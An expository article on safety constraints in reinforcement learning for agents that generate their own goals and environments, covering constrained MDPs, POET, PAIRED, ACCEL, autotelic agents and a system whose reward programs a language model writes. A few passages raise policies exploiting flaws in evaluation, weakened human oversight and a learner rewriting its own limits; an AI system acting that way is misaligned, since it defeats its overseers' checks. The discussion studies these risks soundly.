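# Safety constraints for agents that generate their own goals and environments

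## Constrained learning and agents that make their own tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a score after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to get higher scores. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm. For example, a two-legged robot learning to walk should cover ground quickly but fall in no more than a few of every hundred attempts.

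An engineer who writes such a limit usually has particular terrain in mind, such as a laboratory floor or a known set of obstacle courses. But some learning systems create their own courses. The robot starts on flat ground, and once it walks well there, the system adds a small gap, then a wider one, then a gap followed by a stump, without a list drawn up beforehand. Other systems leave the terrain unchanged and let the robot choose what to attempt, such as running backwards or balancing on one leg. Does a limit on falls written for flat ground still restrain a robot that faces courses and attempts tasks the engineer never thought of?

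How self-generated tasks disrupt a safety constraint depends largely on what the system is allowed to change: the environment (for example, the width of a gap), the starting state or the goal. The best-known systems differ in which of these they change.

### Reward, cost and threshold

At any moment the environment is in some *state*. For the walking robot, the state includes the angles and speeds of its joints, the tilt of its body and the shape of the ground ahead. The agent picks an *action*, such as a set of forces for the hips and knees. The *dynamics* of the environment then determine the next state, perhaps with some randomness, and the agent receives a *reward*. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and today it is usually a neural network. An *episode* is one run, which ends when the robot finishes the course, falls or runs out of time.

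*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) formalizes reinforcement learning in the usual way, as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the possible states and actions, the dynamics, the distribution of starting states and the reward function. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with a discount factor γ slightly below one so that later rewards count less.

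An agent that learns by trial and error learns about gaps partly by falling into them. Researchers call the problem of keeping harm low during training, and not only afterward, *safe exploration*. It matters very much for a machine that can break, but hardly at all in a simulator, where a fall wastes some computing time.

The standard model of safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds two things to an MDP. One is a *cost function*, which gives each step a number c for the harm or danger in it, separate from the reward r. The other is a threshold D. The problem then becomes:

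maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ D

E is the expected value over the randomness in the starting state, the dynamics and the policy. Many versions also discount the costs, and some have several cost functions, each with its own threshold. For the robot, let the cost be 1 at the step where it falls and 0 at every other step. A fall ends the episode, so the total cost is either 0 or 1, and its expected value is the probability of a fall. A threshold of D = 0.05 then permits a fall in up to one episode out of twenty, on average.

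A CMDP keeps the cost separate from the reward because a penalty subtracted from the reward would have to be adjusted for each course. Suppose completing a course earns 300 points in total, a fall loses 100, and the robot has collected 100 points when it reaches a wide gap. It ends with 100 points if it stops there, 300 if it jumps and lands, and none if it jumps and falls. If the probability of falling is p, the jump is worth 300(1 − p) on average, which is more than 100 whenever p is below two thirds. A robot that maximises reward will therefore jump even if it falls six times in ten. With the same chance of falling, the constraint D = 0.05 allows the robot to attempt the jump in at most one episode out of twelve, and optimal policies in a CMDP are sometimes randomised in this way. A larger penalty would also discourage the jump, but the right size depends on how many points lie beyond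 the gap, which varies from one course to the next.

A common training method finds the size of the penalty automatically. It maximises the expected return minus λ times the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit D. The multiplier λ increases while the robot falls more often than the limit allows and decreases, never below zero, while it falls less often. Early in training, before λ has settled, the policy may well break the limit. The final λ also suits only one trade-off between reward and cost, so if the robot moves to a course with more to gain beyond the gap, training has to find λ again.

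The expected cost in this example depends on the ground being flat, although neither the cost function nor the threshold mentions it. A policy that falls once in a hundred episodes on flat ground may fall once in three on a course full of gaps, so it meets D = 0.05 on the first and breaks it on the second, though the constraint is unchanged. A new starting state can also raise the expected cost, since a robot that starts at the edge of a gap is more likely to fall. A new reward leads to a new policy with its own fall rate. A sufficiently new environment may even contain harms that the cost function doesn't count. For example, a robot that stays upright while knocking over a lamp has a cost of zero. A robot can also respect a limit on average over many courses but break it badly on a few.

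### Courses that evolve

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot almost exactly like the one in the opening example. It has a hull and two legs, moves in two dimensions, drives four joints and senses the terrain ahead with ten rangefinders. It walks on obstacle courses that evolve. Five quantities describe each course: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and surface roughness.

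POET keeps a list of pairs, each made up of a course and a neural network that trains on it. The list starts with one flat course and one untrained network. The program then repeats three jobs.

The program makes new courses by mutation. A course can become a parent once its own agent scores at least 200 points on it, which generally means that the robot reaches the end. The program copies the parent's numbers and raises or lowers some of them, for example changing a gap width by 0.4 and a stump height by 0.2. It can produce 512 children in one round. Each child starts with a copy of the parent's agent, which tries the new course. The program discards every child on which that agent scores below 50, since the course is too hard for now, or above 300, since it is too easy to teach much. It ranks the rest by novelty, measured as the average distance between the child's numbers and those of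 the five most similar courses in the present population and the archive. (In another passage, Wang and colleagues write that the lowest-scoring courses enter first.) The experiments allow only 20 active courses at a time, so a child that enters may replace the oldest course.

It also trains every agent on its own course. The method, called evolution strategies, makes 512 slightly altered copies of the network's weights, scores each copy, and shifts the weights toward the copies that did better.

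Finally, it moves agents between courses. At regular intervals the program tries the agents from all the other courses on a given course, both as they are and after one step of training there, and replaces the course's current agent if one of them scores higher. Across three runs, between 49 and 54 per cent of these attempts led to a replacement. In one case, an agent on the flat course had settled into a crouching shuffle. A copy of it moved to a child course with small stumps, stumbled for several hundred iterations, learned to stand up and jump, and then returned to the flat course and replaced the crouching agent. The upright gait eventually scored 349 there, against 309 for the crouch. When Wang and colleagues switched transfers off, the system solved none of the courses in their hardest category.

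In POET, a robot's reward at each step is 130 times the distance it gains, minus small amounts for tilting its hull and for effort. A fall brings a reward of −100 and ends the episode. POET therefore penalizes falls within the reward and has no cost function or threshold. The penalty still affects behavior. When Wang and colleagues trained fresh agents directly on three of POET's hard courses, the agents walked up to the first serious obstacle and froze there until time ran out. One stretched a foot down into a gap and stood still. None scored as high as 40, and a course counts as solved at 230. These agents behave well by the standard of the fall limit but fail at POET's task, whereas POET's own agents learned to leap the same gaps.

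POET filters new courses by the same combined score. A robot that collects 160 points and then falls ends with 60, and its course passes. POET can therefore admit courses on which its current robot falls, as long as the robot falls late enough. No part of the algorithm limits falls in an episode or over the whole run.

### Levels chosen by regret

POET needs the numbers 50 and 300, which its designers picked by hand for one kind of walker. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) looks for a rule that would carry over to other settings, and names the general problem unsupervised environment design (UED). The developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Each way of setting these parameters gives one concrete environment, or *level*. An algorithm then chooses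 which levels the agent should practise on next, based on what the agent can currently do.

Two older methods of generating environments each have a problem. Filling an environment at random seldom produces anything as structured as a maze. An adversary rewarded for lowering the agent's score can easily succeed by walling off the goal completely, and then the agent learns nothing.

The method of Dennis and colleagues, called PAIRED, involves three neural networks. The adversary builds a level: it places the agent first, then the goal, then the obstacles one by one. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, play that level several times each. The algorithm computes the *regret*, in principle the gap between the best achievable return and the return that the protagonist gets. Nobody knows the best achievable return, so PAIRED puts the antagonist in its place:

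regret = (antagonist's highest return) − (protagonist's average return)

The adversary and the antagonist receive this regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. If the adversary walls off the goal, the antagonist and the protagonist both score zero, so the regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing from building impossible levels. It earns a reward when the antagonist can solve a level and the protagonist cannot. If the environment also rewards speed, the adversary earns the most from easy levels with short paths among these, because the antagonist finishes them faster. The adversary therefore tends to build the simplest level that the protagonist still fails, and has to build harder ones as the protagonist improves.

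On human-designed mazes they had never seen, PAIRED's protagonists solved one called Labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials and another called Maze in 18 per cent. Agents trained with the purely hostile adversary solved Labyrinth in 10 per cent of trials and never solved Maze, and agents trained on random levels solved neither. In a second experiment, the adversary applied extra forces to the joints of a simulated one-legged hopper at every time step, so the free parameters changed the physics during an episode, whereas in the mazes they set the floor plan before it began. If all three networks reach an equilibrium, the protagonist's worst-case regret is as small as possible, but this guarantee covers only return. Dennis and colleagues do not measure harm separately, and a protagonist that walks too slowly can have exactly the same regret as one that falls.

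Training an adversary turned out to be slow and unreliable, and it is also unnecessary. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) generates levels at random and focuses on choosing which ones to revisit. The method, PLR, scores every level the agent has seen. Alongside its policy, the agent learns to predict the return it will get from each state, and a level's score is the average size of the errors in these predictions during the agent's last visit. Large errors suggest that the agent has something left to learn. On a level that is far too hard, the agent always fails and predicts that it will, so the errors are small.

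At the start of each episode, PLR either draws a new level or replays an old one. For a replay, it ranks the old levels by score and gives them weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With three stored levels and no further adjustment to the weights, the top level is chosen in about 55 per cent of replays, the second in 27 and the third in 18. A second term raises the odds of replaying levels that the agent has not played for a long time, because their scores are out of date. PLR improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of 16 video games with randomly generated levels.

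Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, then connected PLR to PAIRED. They replaced the prediction error with estimates of regret, for example the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level minus the return it now predicts. They also changed the training so that the agent learns only from replayed levels and plays new random levels only so that the algorithm can score them. Although the agent trains on less data, it generalises better. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) both still use the scheme's buffer of scored levels.

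Random generation is limited because it rarely produces very intricate levels. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) reintroduced mutation in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, with an algorithm called ACCEL. ACCEL takes a level from the buffer, trains the agent on it, and then makes a few small random edits to the level, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the goal. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it, and the level goes into the buffer if its estimated regret is high. The method assumes that a small edit changes regret only a little, so edited versions of a useful level are often useful too. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL built dense mazes, and agents trained on them solved far larger mazes in 53 per cent of trials, against 25 per cent for PLR.

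ACCEL aims to train a single agent for the whole range of levels, while POET produces a collection of specialists, each fitted to its own course. A safety limit for POET's output would have to cover all of these policies, including some that have moved between courses.

In one of their smaller experiments, Parker-Holder and colleagues put an agent in a seven-by-seven grid with lava tiles. Touching lava ends the episode with zero reward, and they remark that such dynamics may be relevant to safety-critical settings. Their method, ACCEL, began with no lava and soon produced levels with more of it than any rival method. Its agent also reached almost perfect returns on those levels, so more danger in the level did not mean more accidents by the end of training. But in this design the agent gets the same zero reward for touching lava as for running out of time, whereas a cost function would distinguish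 the two.

### Agents that choose their own goals

The methods so far vary the environment but keep the goal fixed, such as walking forward or reaching the exit. *Autotelic* agents vary their goals within a fixed environment. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "end", and Colas and colleagues use it for agents that generate and pursue their own goals. Their setting is an MDP without a reward function, so the states, actions, dynamics and starting states are given, but the agent has to supply its own goals and reward functions.

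A goal in their framework pairs a compact representation, such as a set of coordinates, a target image or a sentence like "put the cylinder in the drawer", with a function that measures whether, or how far, the agent has achieved the goal. With coordinates, the function can simply return a reward of 1 if the robot is within some small distance of the target and 0 otherwise. With sentences, the agent may have to learn a classifier for whether the outcome matches the sentence. A single policy takes the current state and goal as inputs, so the same network can make the agent walk left or right depending on the goal.

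In each episode, the agent observes its current state, samples a goal, acts, and stores what happened. It then computes its own rewards with the achievement function and updates its policy. In more advanced designs, it also updates its representation of goals, its achievement functions, and its rule for sampling goals. In simpler designs, the engineer defines the goal space and the rewards, and the agent only selects goals.

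The selection rule has the same role as the filter in POET and regret in PAIRED. A widely used rule is *learning progress*. The agent records how often it succeeds at each goal, compares its recent success rate with a slightly older one, and favours the goals where the difference is greatest. Suppose that in the last hundred attempts success at balancing on one leg went from 20 to 50 per cent, while walking stayed at 98 and somersaults at zero. The agent will mostly practise balancing. Many versions ignore the sign of the difference, so the agent also practises skills that are getting worse. Wang and colleagues mention a similar method, Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning, in which a teacher program picks the sub-tasks with the steepest learning curve.

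The reward in such a system carries no stable information about harm. Many of these agents use a technique called hindsight relabelling when they store an episode. An agent that set out for one place and ended up in another can treat the episode as a success at reaching the second place and learn from it, which greatly reduces the experience it needs. But if the goal space includes "lie on your back", a robot that has just fallen over can count the fall as a success, unless somebody has excluded such goals.

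The word "constraint" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. Colas and colleagues describe a goal as a set of constraints on states that the agent seeks to respect. The agent drops these constraints when it draws its next goal, whereas a safety constraint must hold under every goal, including goals that do not exist yet.

How far these agents direct themselves depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Colas and colleagues give the example of Agent57, a game-playing system that chooses, at the start of each episode, how to weigh exploration against the score. Its makers described this as a way to shape the reward, but if the mechanism that makes the choice counts as part of the agent, the same system sets its own goals. The boundary matters less for safety than the range of possible behaviours, which, as Colas and colleagues also point out, can soon become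 too large for an experimenter to survey. They consider this perhaps the most interesting feature of autotelic agents, but it also makes it difficult to list in advance what an agent must not do.

### Objectives written by a language model

Most autotelic agents draw goals from a space with a regular shape, such as points on a map. The Google DeepMind system in *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) has a much looser goal space. It evolves the reward functions themselves, which a language model writes as short Python programs. The physical environment stays the same.

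A run begins with three or four pairs, each made up of a reward program and a policy. In every generation, the system trains each new policy from scratch on its own reward, then scores every policy under every reward. A pair survives only if its policy does best of the whole population on its own reward and also beats an agent that acts at random. The first condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because a policy trained on a different reward may score higher.

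A language model acting as Planner receives the table and summary figures for how well the policies perform and how much they differ. It sets the number of offspring, picks up to three parents for each, and writes an instruction in ordinary English. A second call to a language model, the Mutator, turns the instruction into code. One instruction was for a "High-Speed Coordinated Backward Gallop" from the cheetah, a simulated running robot, and the policy trained on the resulting program learned to run backwards. Other policies crawled or jumped in place. In a card-table environment, the programs started with simple goals, such as cards in ascending order, and moved on to patterns with prime numbers and divisibility.

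Bolouri and colleagues tested the system on the card table and on three simulated machines. The final populations averaged 0.38 on their 0-to-1 scale of behavioural diversity, against 0.22 for a version without the Planner. They acknowledge that this comparison is weakened because each method's diversity is measured relative to the rewards it invented itself. On the card table, gemini-4-argon, the strongest of the three language models they tried, gave a final diversity 62 per cent higher than gemini-3.5-flash and 110 per cent higher than gemini-3.8-flash. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the objectives will become more varied, and so harder to foresee, as language models improve.

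Before a policy trains on a new reward program, the system only checks the program's syntax and runs it once in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. A program that fails goes back to the Mutator, which gets up to three more attempts. These checks catch broken code, but they don't test how a policy will behave after training on the program. For example, a program that rewards the hopper for every hard landing on its torso is valid Python and runs without error. It would survive selection if its policy became the best in the population at hard landings.

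This is harmless in simulation. For use outside simulation, the paper's responsible-use statement warns of unintended goals, policies that exploit flaws in the evaluation, and weaker human oversight. It calls for sandboxing, restricted permissions, independent evaluation, human approval before deployment, and reliable ways to halt the system and roll it back. These measures apply to the people and machinery around the learner, and none is a condition within the training problem, as "expected cost at most D" is. A person who approves each policy could apply such a condition by hand, but the system trains many policies in a run, and the person would have to know what to look for in each. Language models can also write their own training problems, which raises the further concern that a learner might rewrite its own limits.

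### What each method changes

In POET, PAIRED, PLR and ACCEL, the designer still decides what can occur. POET's gaps are never more than 10 units wide and its stumps never more than 5 units high, however long the program runs. Only the frequency and order of each kind of course change. An engineer can therefore at least examine the extremes before training starts.

Wang and colleagues regard the ceiling as a shortcoming of their first version. They propose descriptions of terrain that could grow without limit, robot bodies that evolve along with the courses, and a separate reward function for each course. Bolouri and colleagues, coming from the other side, name the joint evolution of objectives and environments as a direction for further work. A system with all these additions would change the dynamics, the reward and the range of possible worlds together. The systems as their inventors first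 described them are more modest:

| Method | Dynamics | Starting state | Reward | Set of possible environments | Cost function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Mutation alters the terrain | Not among the mutated quantities | Same formula on every course | Constant, within limits on the obstacles | None; a fall subtracts 100 from the reward |
| PAIRED | Adversary places obstacles or, with the hopper, applies forces | Adversary places the agent in the maze | Same formula, but the goal moves | Constant, given the free parameters | None |
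| PLR | Varies with the level that PLR selects | Varies with the level | Same rules across levels | Constant, given the level generator | None |
| ACCEL | Edits alter walls, lava or terrain | Not among the edits | Same formula, but the goal can move | Constant, given the free parameters | None; lava ends the episode with zero reward |
| Autotelic agents | No change | No change | Agent computes it from the goal it has chosen | No change, though the set of goals may grow | None in the general loop |
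| Habitats | No change | No change | Language model writes new reward programs | No change | None |

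## What it means for a safety constraint to hold

To limit a robot's falls in one of these systems, an engineer has to add a cost function and a threshold, and define what it means to meet the limit. In a single environment, the CMDP requires the expected cost of an episode to be at most the threshold, D. With many environments, the limit can hold in at least four senses, and a robot can satisfy one while badly failing another.

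### Which environments, and how strictly

The most lenient sense is an average over the task distribution. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state it for a *contextual CMDP*. A context x is a list of numbers that describes one task, such as the gap width and stump height of a course or the position of a goal. Each context has its own dynamics, reward function, cost function and distribution of starting states, while the threshold D is the same for all of them. Let V(x) be the expected cost of an episode in context x under the agent's policy, and let φ be the *target distribution*, the probabilities with which contexts come up in the tasks the agent is meant to master. The condition is:

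E_φ[V(x)] ≤ D

A type of course that comes up with probability φ(x) can then have a cost of up to D/φ(x) per episode if all other courses have zero cost. With D = 1, a type that comes up once in a thousand episodes can have a cost of 1,000 per episode.

In a stricter sense, a constraint holds only if V(x) ≤ D in every environment of a fixed set. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) adopts a version of this for robots whose bodies or surroundings change during their lifetime. The policy has to stay within the cost limit on its current task and on every earlier training task. A policy that meets the limit in every environment also meets it on average over any mixture of them, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. A generator that only changes how often each environment appears therefore can't make the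 policy violate the constraint.

Both conditions still allow accidents because they limit an expected value. A limit of one fall in twenty episodes permits 50,000 falls in a million episodes. In the third sense, a constraint holds only if the limit is met at every step of every run. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) comes closer to this by limiting the expected cost at each step, so low costs at some steps can't offset an excess at another. If the cost is the force of each footfall, a robot can't make up for one violent landing by treading softly for the rest of the course. The strictest version rules out certain states altogether, so even a small probability of reaching them violates the constraint. A robot that falls in one episode out of a thousand has a 63 per cent chance of falling at least once in a thousand episodes.

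Finally, a limit might hold in environments that nobody listed. The contextual CMDP does not require this, because Koprulu and colleagues define the cost function only for contexts in a set X fixed beforehand. Any conclusion about a new environment requires an assumption that connects it to the old ones. A lemma in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes smoothness, meaning that a small change in the context changes the dynamics and the cost only a little. The probability of entering an unsafe state is then at most α + Lδ, where α is the probability in the original environment, δ is the distance between the two contexts and L is the sensitivity to change.

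Suppose a robot falls in 2 per cent of episodes on flat ground, and L is 0.1 per unit of gap width. On a course with a gap of 0.4 units, the typical size of a POET mutation, the robot falls in at most 6 per cent of episodes. At POET's maximum width of 10 units, the bound is 102 per cent, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. If the robot can clear 3 units but not 3.1, L is far larger and the bound becomes useless at smaller gaps. If the context describes only gaps and stumps, δ is undefined for a patch of ice.

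### A generator that adds stairs

The average sense is the usual one in constrained reinforcement learning, and it is the easiest to upset. Let D be 1, and take a policy that costs 0.5 per episode on flat courses and 8 on courses with stairs. If a share p of the courses has stairs, the mean cost is

0.5(1 − p) + 8p = 0.5 + 7.5p

With 5 per cent stairs, the mean is 0.875 and the constraint holds. If a generator raises the share p to 40 per cent, the mean rises to 3.5, even though the policy behaves exactly as before on each kind of course. The mean reaches the limit when 7.5p = 0.5, or at about 6.7 per cent stairs, so fewer than two extra stair courses in every hundred are enough to break the constraint. If the constraint must hold in every environment, the policy is unsafe even at the original 5 per cent.

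How far can the mean move in general? Let ϱ be the generator's new distribution. The *total variation distance* between φ and ϱ is the amount of probability one would have to move from some environments to others to turn φ into ϱ. In the example it is 0.35. The change in mean cost is

E_ϱ[V(x)] − E_φ[V(x)] = Σ (ϱ(x) − φ(x)) V(x)

with the sum running over all environments. Environments that have become more common contribute positive terms, and their weights add up to the total variation distance, TV. If no environment costs more than C_max, these terms add up to at most C_max × TV. Environments that have become rarer can only lower the sum, since costs are never negative. Swapping φ and ϱ gives the same limit for a fall in the mean, so:

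|E_ϱ[V(x)] − E_φ[V(x)]| ≤ C_max × TV(φ, ϱ)

For the stairs, the bound is 8 × 0.35 = 2.8, close to the true change of 2.625. An engineer can also use the bound to work out how much probability the generator can safely move. The policy starts 0.125 below the limit, so the generator can move up to 0.125/8, or about 1.6 per cent, of the probability.

The bound is uninformative about environments that had probability zero. If the generator introduces icy slopes in a tenth of episodes, C_max has to cover the cost on ice, which nobody has measured. The old constraint doesn't help, because two policies that behave identically on flat ground and stairs have the same mean cost under φ even if one falls constantly on ice. C_max is known when the cost function has a built-in maximum, such as 1 when a fall ends the episode. But if the generator moves entirely to new kinds of course, TV is 1, and the bound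 only limits the change in mean cost to C_max, which is true for any two distributions.

### During training and afterwards

If a robot learns in a place where its falls do damage, the limit has to cover training as well. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, allow violations during learning but add them up and require the total to stay small. Koprulu and colleagues adapt this total, the *constraint violation regret*, to a changing curriculum:

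Σ max(0, E_ϱₗ[Vₗ(x)] − D)

The sum runs over the training episodes l. Vₗ is the expected cost under the policy in use at episode l, and ϱₗ is the distribution from which that episode's task is drawn. The target distribution φ does not appear in the sum, so a generator that offers only flat ground can keep the regret at zero while training a robot that later falls on every staircase. A robot may also fall often on hard training courses and then be very safe under φ. Safe Curriculum Generation, the method that Koprulu and colleagues propose, is designed to keep the regret low as training moves toward φ.

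The "max" stops safe episodes from cancelling unsafe ones. If the robot with the stairs policy spends 1,000 episodes at 40 per cent stairs, each adds an excess of 2.5, for a total of 2,500. When stairs return to 5 per cent, the mean is 0.125 below the limit, so 20,000 such episodes would cancel the whole excess in a plain signed sum. With the max, the total stays at 2,500. The practical reason for this is that avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash, as Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*. Some cancellation remains even in the stricter version, because the max applies after averaging over ϱₗ. At 5 per cent stairs, the regret does not grow, although every stair course exceeds the limit by 7.

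Theorists usually aim for a total violation that is *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it grows like the square root of that number, the total is around 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, ignoring constants. The agent keeps violating the limit, but its average excess per episode falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

Avoiding violations entirely during training requires prior knowledge. In the zero-violation case of *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), the agent starts with a policy that is already strictly within the limit, and even then the guarantee holds only with high probability. Standing still might be such a policy for a robot on POET's motionless terrain, but not necessarily for PAIRED's hopper, because the adversary pushes on its joints.

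A small total constraint violation also doesn't guarantee that the last policy is safe, because a few bad policies barely affect a long sum. Theorists address this by proving *last-iterate convergence*, which means that the policies themselves converge to an optimal safe one. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) achieves this with a total violation that hardly grows, but it assumes that rewards, costs and thresholds come from fixed distributions.

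### Three arguments that fixed constraints fail

Any of three arguments may lead people to doubt that a constraint written for fixed tasks can bind an open-ended learner. The arguments rest on different premises, and each, if sound, shows that the constraint fails to hold in a different sense.

The stairs example shows how the mean cost can exceed D without any change in the policy. The argument needs three premises: the constraint limits a mean over tasks, the policy's cost exceeds D on some of those tasks, and the generator can make those tasks more frequent. It doesn't affect a constraint that must hold in every environment. If stairs make up 5 per cent of the courses where the robot will work, a generator that trains it on 40 per cent breaks the limit on the mean only during training, and the practice may well make the robot safer later. The argument applies after training only if the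 agent goes on generating its own tasks in use, because then no fixed φ describes them. The designer also has some control over the third premise and can build a generator that takes cost into account.

A second argument is that the cost function may have no value for an object that the function's author did not expect, or may not count the harm, as with the robot that stays upright while knocking over a lamp. The agent then satisfies the constraint as written while doing damage.

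This argument defeats the fourth sense, safety in environments nobody listed. It also makes the every-step sense of little use in those environments, because even strict adherence to a limit on the wrong number gives no protection. The argument applies only weakly to POET as Wang and colleagues built it, because all of its courses consist of the same few kinds of obstacle. For autotelic agents, it applies even without a new environment. An agent with new goals may start to throw objects it previously only pushed, causing harms that were always possible but that no earlier goal had made likely.

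The remaining argument is that a policy can be unsafe even when the cost function is correct. A policy learns which actions are safe through experience with particular dynamics. Under different dynamics, the same action in the same state can lead to a different outcome. Unless the policy detects the difference before it causes harm, its costs go up.

A safety constraint that holds in training can fail under new conditions. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight constrained learning algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Each policy learned on a single patient and then treated nine others, whose bodies respond differently to insulin. The test episodes also lasted seven simulated days instead of one. On the training patients, seven of the algorithms met the researchers'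 targets of keeping blood glucose in the healthy range more than 80 per cent of the time and a risk index below 5. On the new patients, all seven missed both targets. Time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, to between 74 and 78 per cent. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, did slightly better on the new patients, but kept glucose in range less than 40 per cent of the time in both groups. Training on one patient is an extreme case. A generator exposes its learner to far more variety, which may reduce the drop, but the drop would still matter whenever the generator moves beyond that variety.

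When the dynamics are new, an agent cannot guarantee that a constraint holds at every step, because judging an action safe requires predicting where it leads. If the agent keeps learning, the constraint may also fail in environments where it used to hold, because training on the newest environment may worsen behaviour in older ones. Coursey and colleagues tested this with a simulated cheetah that loses a leg, recovers it and loses the other, under a constant speed limit. CPO, a standard constrained method, incurred about a fifteenth of the total constraint cost of an unconstrained learner. But when it returned to an earlier body, it had lost reward equal to 59 per cent of what it had gained there, against 24 per cent for the unconstrained learner.

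Safe EWC, one of Coursey and colleagues' own methods, penalises safety violations and resists changes to network weights that mattered on earlier tasks. With the cheetah, it improved on CPO in both safety and memory. But with a robot arm that had to close a drawer or push a button without tipping a coffee mug, it completed only 14 per cent of its tasks, against 89 per cent for the unconstrained learner. These results show how hard it is to combine safety with memory, but they are weaker evidence that agents forget safety. Coursey and colleagues measure forgetting as lost reward or success, and they point out that a cheetah that runs badly seldom exceeds a speed limit.

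### Guarantees for tasks that drift

*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2022) studies *non-stationary* CMDPs, in which the rewards, the constraint and the dynamics can all change from one episode to the next. It measures these changes with *variation budgets*, which add up the differences between consecutive episodes. A further budget adds up the changes in the optimal policy. The algorithm periodically discards old data and resets its policy to random actions so that it explores afresh.

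Suppose that there are finitely many states and that in every episode some policy stays within the limit by a known margin. Over M episodes with a total budget B, the violation then grows at most like M^(2/3) × B^(1/3), leaving out factors for the size of the problem and the margin. Dividing by M gives the average excess per episode:

(B/M)^(1/3)

For a million episodes, this is 0.01 if B is 1, and 0.1 if B is 1,000. If B is also a million, it is 1, and more training doesn't help. The average excess is guaranteed to approach zero only if the average change per episode does too. The bound is on the signed sum, so safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones.

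Ding and Lavaei assume that the agent knows the budgets in advance. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) remove that assumption in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* and prove zero violation, again as a signed sum, given enough episodes. The condition in their main theorem requires more than 10^40 episodes for a toy problem with ten states, ten actions and ten steps per episode. Conditions like this tend to be very pessimistic, but the theorem guarantees nothing for a run of realistic length.

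Other researchers ask what is possible without any limit on how much the environment changes. Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that if an adversary chooses the constraints, no algorithm can guarantee that both its violations and its shortfall in reward are sublinear, when the shortfall is measured against the best fixed policy that satisfies the constraints on average over the whole run. That policy may exceed the limit now because later constraints will be lax, which the learner can't know in advance. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues therefore let the guarantee weaken as the environment changes. Over T episodes, violation and shortfall both grow like √T + C, where C adds up how far each episode's rewards and costs lie from a single fixed reference. This time, slack in one episode can't offset a violation in another. C is a harsh measure for a curriculum, because if the costs change once,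 halfway through, and then stay the same, C grows in proportion to T even though the variation budget is small.

Two later papers avoid the dependence on C in exchange for other limitations. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that keeps violations near √T, without cancellation, even when an adversary picks the costs. It compares the learner only with policies that are safe in every episode, so at least one such policy must exist, and the learner must observe the full cost function after each episode. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) also achieves sublinear violation under arbitrary change, but with cancellation, and it guarantees only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best unconstrained reward. Here ρ, between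 0 and 1, is the margin by which the safest policy satisfies the constraints. The guaranteed fraction is a fifth when ρ is 0.25, and at most half for any ρ.

Both papers hold the dynamics fixed, but POET changes them when it makes a gap in the course wider. Treating the course as part of the state would let a single set of dynamics cover all courses, but the generator would then change the starting state, which these models also hold fixed, and the number of states would grow enormously. There is less theory for dynamics that an adversary controls. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) allows extreme changes, but only at steps of the episode that are known to be unreliable, and it bounds lost reward, not harm.

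Safety constraints are easier to uphold for agents that change only their goals, because the constraint doesn't drift as long as the cost function stays the same. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues note that algorithms already exist for finite CMDPs of this kind that keep both violation and lost reward sublinear. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) separates changes in rewards from changes in constraints for bandits, which are problems with actions but no states. Its bound is again √T + C, but C now counts only changes in the constraints, so the rewards can change arbitrarily without weakening it. With such results, the argument about moving averages no longer applies to an autotelic agent in a fixed environment, but the argument about the cost function still does, since the theory takes the costs as given.

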